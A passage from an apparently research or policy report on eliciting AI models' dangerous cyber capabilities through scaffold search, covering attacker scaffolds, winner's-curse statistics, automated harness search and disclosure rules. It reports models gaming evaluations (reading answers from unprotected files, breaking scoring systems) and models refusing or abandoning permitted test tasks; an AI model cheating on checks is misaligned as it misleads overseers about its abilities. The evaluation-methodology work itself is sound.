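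These cases also strengthen the objection that one skilled builder can equip many unskilled users. Anthropic says that the way of working it documented in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that public frameworks reproduce much of the same scaffolding. Other developers could have arrived at a similar design without copying GTG-1002's software. Either way, the design matters to evaluators because it is now free to download.

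To simulate a skilled attacker, an evaluator could roughly reproduce the GTG-1002 scaffold with a coding product, open-source tools and a layer that manages subagents and keeps records. How much this would raise the score is unknown, because no published case reports how the same attack would have gone without the added layer. In laboratory tests, the effect of specialised cyber scaffolds has ranged from almost none to very large. If the threat is a state that may have a better private scaffold, a score from this reconstruction is only a minimum.

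Most documented attackers also had a person in the loop, which a fully automated test leaves out. GTG-1002's operators spent a few minutes on decisions that could redirect hours of the agent's work. An evaluator could allow a tester the same few minutes, or at least have the scaffold prompt the model to continue when it gives up, as the Indonesian attacker did by hand. But the test should not give the agent help that the attacker would lack, such as a capture-the-flag scorer that confirms each correct answer. GTG-1002's operators had to do that checking themselves.

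A can grow within months. Google reported attackers' early interest in agents, and nine months later it described agents being used in live intrusions. Most of the known ARTEX control panels appeared after the software was no longer on GitHub. An evaluator should therefore check shortly before testing which scaffolds are in circulation, and should not remove one from A just because its original host has taken it down.

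## Running a scaffold search and reporting its result

To estimate what a skilled attacker could get from a model, an evaluator has to try several scaffolds and keep the best. The winning score tends to be too high because part of the lead is usually luck. Retesting the winning scaffold on fresh tasks removes most of this error. The score can also be too low because the search may have missed a better scaffold. Retesting doesn't reveal this, so the evaluator also has to report how extensively they searched.

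### How the best score misleads

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, and each scaffold has a true success rate of 40% on tasks of this kind. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will average about 51%, even though the scaffolds are equally good. An evaluator who compared the best score with a 50% threshold would often conclude that the model had crossed it.

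For N equally good scaffolds, the best observed score averages about

μ + cσ√(1 − ρ),

where μ is the true score, σ is the standard error and ρ is the correlation between the scaffolds' errors. The constant c is the average of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws. Errors are usually correlated because the scaffolds face the same tasks, and an easy batch of tasks raises every score together. With a correlation of 0.5, the best score averages about 48%. A longer search makes the problem worse. With 60 scaffolds and independent errors, the average rises to 56%.

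If the evaluator runs the winning scaffold on 50 new tasks, its expected score is 40%, because the luck that helped it win the search does not carry over. The score from a single test of this size can still be far from 40%, since its standard error is again 6.9 points. With 200 new tasks, the standard error falls to 3.5 points.

Suppose an eleventh scaffold, which the evaluator never tried, would have scored 60%. The fresh test still gives about 40%, which is accurate for the winning scaffold but underestimates the model's capability by 20 points. Even the inflated 51% is 9 points too low. Inflation from luck can't serve as a safety margin, because its size doesn't depend on what the search missed.

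Statisticians call the inflation the winner's curse. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) credits Xu and others with formally analyzing it for searches that use earlier results to decide what to try next. It also cites work by Wang and others in which automatically improved scaffolds overfitted when the search and the final report used the same benchmark.

### Automated search, step by step

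An AI agent can now do much of the search. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started from a scaffold with one tool, a command line, and improved it in a loop:

1. The model attempts every task twice in the current scaffold.
2. A second agent reads the logs and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
3. A third agent edits the scaffold, for example by changing a tool, the prompt or the memory file. It records the failure behind each edit, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
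4. The next round of attempts tests those predictions, and the program undoes edits that did not work. After ten rounds, it keeps the version with the highest score.

All three agents used GPT-5.4. About a third of the tasks that the editing agent expected to fix started passing, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. The agent was much worse at predicting which tasks its edits would break, and identified only 11% of them. An evaluator who runs such a search should therefore rerun every task after each edit, including those that already passed.

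Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, used a looser procedure. They gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a folder with the code, scores and logs of every earlier scaffold, and asked it to propose new ones. On text classification, the median proposed scaffold scored 50.0% when Claude Code could read the logs, but only 34.6% when it had just the code and scores. Adding summaries of the logs raised that median only to 34.9%. These medians are more convincing than a comparison of the best scaffolds because they don't depend on selecting the highest score.

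Neither search took long. Lin and colleagues' ten rounds lasted about 32 hours, and a typical Meta-Harness run tried about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. Neither paper reports what its search cost, but a search can take substantial computing. Ten rounds with two attempts at each of 89 tasks come to 1,780 attempts, not counting the work of the agents that read logs and make edits.

The gains varied with the tasks:

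| Search | Model | Tasks used for the reported score | Comparison scaffold | Scaffold found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Harness Engineering | GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2, same 89 as the search | 69.7% | 77.0% |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Verified, not used in the search | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| Meta-Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2, same 89 as the search | 74.7% | 76.4% |
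| Meta-Harness | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2, same 89 as the search | 33.7% | 37.6% |
| Meta-Harness | GPT-OSS-120B | Text classification, separate test sets | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Meta-Harness | Average of five models | 200 new olympiad-level maths problems | 34.1% | 38.8% |

### How much of the gain is real

The rise from 69.7% to 77.0% is 13 more successes in 178 attempts. Lin and colleagues used all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in the search, so they had none left to test the winner on. If ten equally good versions each had one run of this size, with independent errors, the best would beat the average by about 5 points through luck. The actual effect of luck is smaller, because every version faced the same tasks and some were probably easy or too hard for all of them. Still, luck could explain a good part of the gain.

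Lin and colleagues conclude that the scaffold captures general engineering experience, partly because it also helped other models. Scores rose by 10.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But those models attempted the same 89 tasks, and advice learned from a set of tasks could help any model on that set without helping on other tasks. The memory file held 12 lessons about awkward cases, including one about cancelling work queued over a limit. That file alone raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.6 points.

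SWE-bench Verified is a better check because the tasks were new, and there the gain shrank to 0.4 points, or two tasks out of 500, although the searched scaffold used 12% fewer tokens. That scaffold may have been too specialised, or the starting scaffold may have left little room for improvement on these tasks.

Lee and colleagues also used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to search for a scaffold and to report its score. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and they checked the scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks. Their reason makes sense for a team trying to improve a coding agent, but a safety evaluator needs to know what the model would do on other tasks. Their score of 76.4% matches the best score for Opus 4.6 in Guo and colleagues' data. If both scores come from the same submission, part of the 18-point gap between that scaffold and Claude Code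 may come from tuning to the benchmark.

Their other experiments used separate test sets and are better evidence that a search can work. On text classification, the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the search tasks, but the selected one scored 48.6% on the test sets. Harder test questions may explain some of the drop. The selected scaffold still beat the best hand-designed one by 7.7 points, and by 2.9 points on nine further datasets. On maths, the scaffold helped all five models. Lee and colleagues call all five "held-out", although they had used one of them to choose the scaffold. The other four gained about 5 points on average, so the mistake does not undermine the result. The scaffold beat a standard method of looking up similar problems by only 1.3 points.

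Testing on new tasks doesn't remove every kind of overfitting. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined 16 Meta-Harness searches and warns that a gain on test tasks may come from a quirk those tasks share with the search tasks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, scaffolds scored nearly perfectly on the test set even though the search had left out several task types. The paper recommends separating overfitting from the effect of extra model calls, which can raise both search and test scores. It also tried choosing the winner on a separate validation set, which helped in some searches but did not close the gap between search and test scores.

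*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) likewise objects that earlier studies did not compare searches with simpler uses of the same budget, such as repeated attempts at each task. When it matched the budgets and adapted scaffolds to specific tasks, the search beat the simpler method by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on a set of games called EdgeBench. Searching can therefore improve results more than extra attempts would, but an evaluator has to make this comparison to know whether a particular search did.

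### Cheap search in the hands of attackers

Attackers can use the same methods. Lin and colleagues have released their code, and Lee and colleagues used a commercial coding product to propose their scaffolds. Someone who could not design a good scaffold may now be able to set up a search that finds one. An evaluator who assumes that only experts have custom scaffolds will therefore underestimate some attackers.

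Evaluators have some advantages over attackers in searching for a scaffold. They can use versions of a model that don't refuse, and they have large sets of automatically scored tasks. An attacker who runs the search on a developer's service would make hundreds or thousands of suspicious attempts, which the developer could notice. Attackers also get poor feedback from a live target, and Wei and colleagues found workflow search erratic even with a proper development set.

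Attackers, though, do not need a scaffold that works on new tasks. An attacker with a copy of the target's software can search directly for a scaffold that breaks it. An evaluator would call a scaffold that works only on that software overfitted, but it is enough for the attacker. The large gain from task-specific search on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that this could matter, although puzzle games are a poor guide to security software.

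A short scaffold search is most useful to evaluators when they have little time, since a 32-hour run fits into even a brief period of access. Attackers benefit most if they can test repeatedly on a copy of their target. To estimate what such attackers could achieve, an evaluator could run a search on one realistic target and report the result separately from the general test score.

### Searches that reward cheating

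A search can also favour a scaffold because the model cheats more in it. The effect could be large, since METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon rose from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success.

Suppose a model in scaffold A solves 40% of tasks honestly and never cheats. In scaffold B, it solves 35% honestly and passes another 15% by cheating. A search that accepts every success would choose B, at 50%. If the evaluator then removed the cheating, B's score would fall to 35%, below the 40% from A. The evaluator needs to identify cheating before choosing the scaffold, or the final score can be too low.

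A fresh test set won't help if its tasks have the same flaw. For example, a model that finds the expected answer in an unprotected file can do the same on new tasks. Evaluators should repair the flaw where possible and rerun the affected attempts in every scaffold. They should also keep a separate record of the cheating, because breaking into a scoring system may itself show a dangerous skill.

The agent that conducts the search could cheat too. Lin and colleagues let theirs write only to the scaffold's folder. It could not alter the scoring program, replace the model or raise the reasoning level. These restrictions prevent the most obvious shortcuts but don't stop the agent from writing a prompt that leads the tested model to exploit a faulty task.

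### Reading transcripts for failures that can be fixed

Evaluators can find many problems by reading transcripts before they design a new scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute did this with the 6,390 ReAct transcripts from its security tests. One model, labelled B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It called the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to submit refusals. Other models stopped partway and asked the user for help, or repeated the same actions.

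B4's success rate per attempt could have been up to 30 points higher if it had engaged in those attempts, but the true effect may have been much smaller. The transcripts showed what to change, but the institute did not fix the faults and rerun the tests, so it could not say whether any model would have solved more tasks.

The scaffold ended an attempt if the record outgrew the model's context window, and it did not return the model's earlier reasoning to the model. OpenAI later found that discarding reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. The institute's models were older, and some barely used their reasoning mode, so the effect here could have been small. But returning the reasoning is an easy change and would be a sensible early test in a search.

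Automated checks make a large review affordable. The institute paid about £30 to have another model check 90 transcripts for one type of statement, so checking all 6,390 at that rate would have cost roughly £2,100. But the results depend on the method. A keyword search found usage-policy warnings in 31% of the transcripts of a model labelled B5, while the automated check, which covered a much smaller sample, found almost no sign of refusal in that model.

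*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from METR, the British and American government institutes and other organisations, describes the same difficulty. The researchers investigated unexpectedly low scores on security tasks and found that some agents had called key steps "too dangerous". Searching for words such as "sorry" caught some refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The guide recommends reading a sample by hand, building a more flexible check and testing it against human judgement.

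Successful attempts need the same attention, especially during a search, because an evaluator who reads only failures will keep fixing problems that lower the score and miss those that inflate it. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful attempts that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Either pattern can reveal that the model took a shortcut.

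### Paying outsiders to search

An evaluator can also find scaffolds it has missed by holding a competition. In 2025, Palisade Research opened two capture-the-flag contests to teams using AI, one with about 400 teams in total and the other with about 8,000. The AI teams ranked in the top 5% and top 10%, and the prizes came to $7,500. Palisade proposed using such bounties to complement elicitation by an evaluator's own staff.

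A contest brings in ideas from people the evaluator would not have hired, and new tasks reduce the risk that models have memorised the answers. At $7,500, a contest is also a cheap way to check an evaluator's claim that no easy improvement exists.

Contest results are harder to interpret than those of a controlled search. Teams may use different models and budgets, so their ranking does not isolate the effect of the scaffold. The best of many teams also benefits from luck, as the best of many scaffolds does, so the evaluator would have to rerun the winning agent on other tasks. Contests work poorly for unreleased models, and participants keep whatever hacking scaffolds they build. UK AISI had more control when it bought scaffolds earlier, since it could test each submission itself.

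### What developers disclose

Readers can judge a search only if they know what the evaluator tried. The Future of Life Institute's comparison from November 2025, which found no reported elicitation methods for five of eight developers, contains these details for the other three:

| Developer and model | Scaffolding | Attempts and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Context resets and automatic summaries in a cyber test | Flexible token limits in cyber tests; five attempts in a virology test |
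| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Used "where relevant", without saying in which tests | 12 attempts in cyber tests; repeated runs in AI research tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning and reflection loops in tests of cyber skills, AI research and deception | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 of two hours in AI research tests |

These entries show that each developer did some elicitation, but none gives the number of scaffolds tried or the score in a plain loop. A reader cannot tell whether the developer chose the best of two scaffolds or the best of 60, which would require a much larger allowance for luck.

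Reporting has been uneven since then. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores with settings and costs, whereas OpenAI's launch page led with the higher score. METR has described the scaffolds and token limits it used to measure time horizons, and has reported scaffold comparisons that showed no clear gain. Such negative results are useful because they show how extensive the search was.

### The case for mandatory disclosure

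Zhang and colleagues argue that scores for long agent tasks cannot support comparisons between models unless evaluators disclose the scaffold. They propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. They also want evaluators to either use one scaffold for every model or vary models and scaffolds together. The smallest version of the second design tests two models in two scaffolds, with the same tasks and stopping rules.

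The argument is even stronger for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a developer may use a low score to justify a release. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer with a weak scaffold has a strong incentive not to disclose it. The card would need some additions, because its headings describe the finished scaffold. A developer could complete them all without revealing how many other scaffolds it tried or which tasks it used to choose among them.

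Naming a product is not enough either. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested version 1.5.0 of their scaffold for small models in the main comparison, but used a later version for experiments on its individual parts, three of which did not exist in version 1.5.0. They also found four defects that a suite of 625 automated tests had missed. One was a switch that should have turned off a whole feature for testing but turned off only part of it, so an evaluator relying on it would have measured the wrong thing.

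There are reasonable objections to publishing everything. A strong hacking scaffold could help attackers, and developers may regard their internal tools as trade secrets. Publishing prompts can also spoil future tests, so the UK AI Security Institute withheld the exact wording of its 144-word system prompt but described its contents. Mandatory disclosure could likewise require developers to describe the scaffold and the search publicly and give an independent reviewer full access. Developers have little excuse for withholding the number of scaffolds tried, the token budget and the scores, since these would rarely help an attacker.

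Disclosure alone will not stop a developer from selecting a scaffold that gives a convenient score, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer would have to see the rejected scaffolds and their results, and could judge the choice much better if the developer had registered the search plan in advance.

### A combined procedure

An evaluator can combine a common scaffold with a search, and so obtain one score for comparing models and another that is closer to what a skilled user could reach. A workable procedure would be:

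1. Before seeing any results, fix the common scaffold, the threshold and the limits of the search. The limits should cover staff time, computing and the number of scaffolds, and should reflect the attacker in question.
2. Divide the tasks into a development set, a validation set and a test set. Keep closely related tasks together, so that a solution learned in one set does not give away the answer in another.
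3. Run the common scaffold on the development set, read the transcripts and repair faults in the tasks and tools. Rerun every scaffold that the repairs affect.
4. Search on the development set, by hand or with an agent. Include public scaffolds that attackers use, and compare the results with extra attempts in the common scaffold at the same total cost.
5. Choose the winner on the validation set, after marking cheating as failure.
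6. Run the common scaffold and the winner on the test set, with equal token budgets and numbers of attempts. Mark both by the same criteria, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends, and read the transcripts again.
7. Publish both scores, with their uncertainty and a record of the search.

For the model that scored 30% in the common scaffold and 55% in the best one, an invented report might look like this:

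| | Common scaffold | Best scaffold found |
|---|---|---|
| Development score | 31% | 63% |
| Test score | 30% | 55% |
| Scaffolds tried | 1 | 12 |
| Token budget per attempt | 8 million | 8 million |
| Attempts per task | 5 | 5 |
| Staff time | 2 days | 3 weeks |

Readers could see from the 8-point fall in the second column that the search had inflated the winner's score, though the test score of 55% would still exceed the 50% threshold. If the fall were much larger, METR's guidelines suggest also testing an agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks, in case overfitting has made the winner worse on new ones. METR also recommends testing the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether it gives a reasonable score.

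The procedure's main practical weakness is that it needs many tasks. If an evaluator divides 90 tasks equally among three sets, a score of 40% on the final 30 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. An evaluator with so few tasks could skip the validation set and choose the scaffold using the development tasks, since the test set will still show whether luck inflated the chosen scaffold's development score. *HarnessCompass* (2026), another study of automated search, kept 450 tasks for the final test, but few sets of dangerous-capability tasks are that large.

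A test set also becomes less useful with repeated use. If the evaluator sees a disappointing test score, changes the scaffold and reruns the test, the test tasks have become part of the search. After several such rounds, the evaluator needs new tasks. Otherwise, the published score will again be partly luck, even though the report calls it a held-out result.
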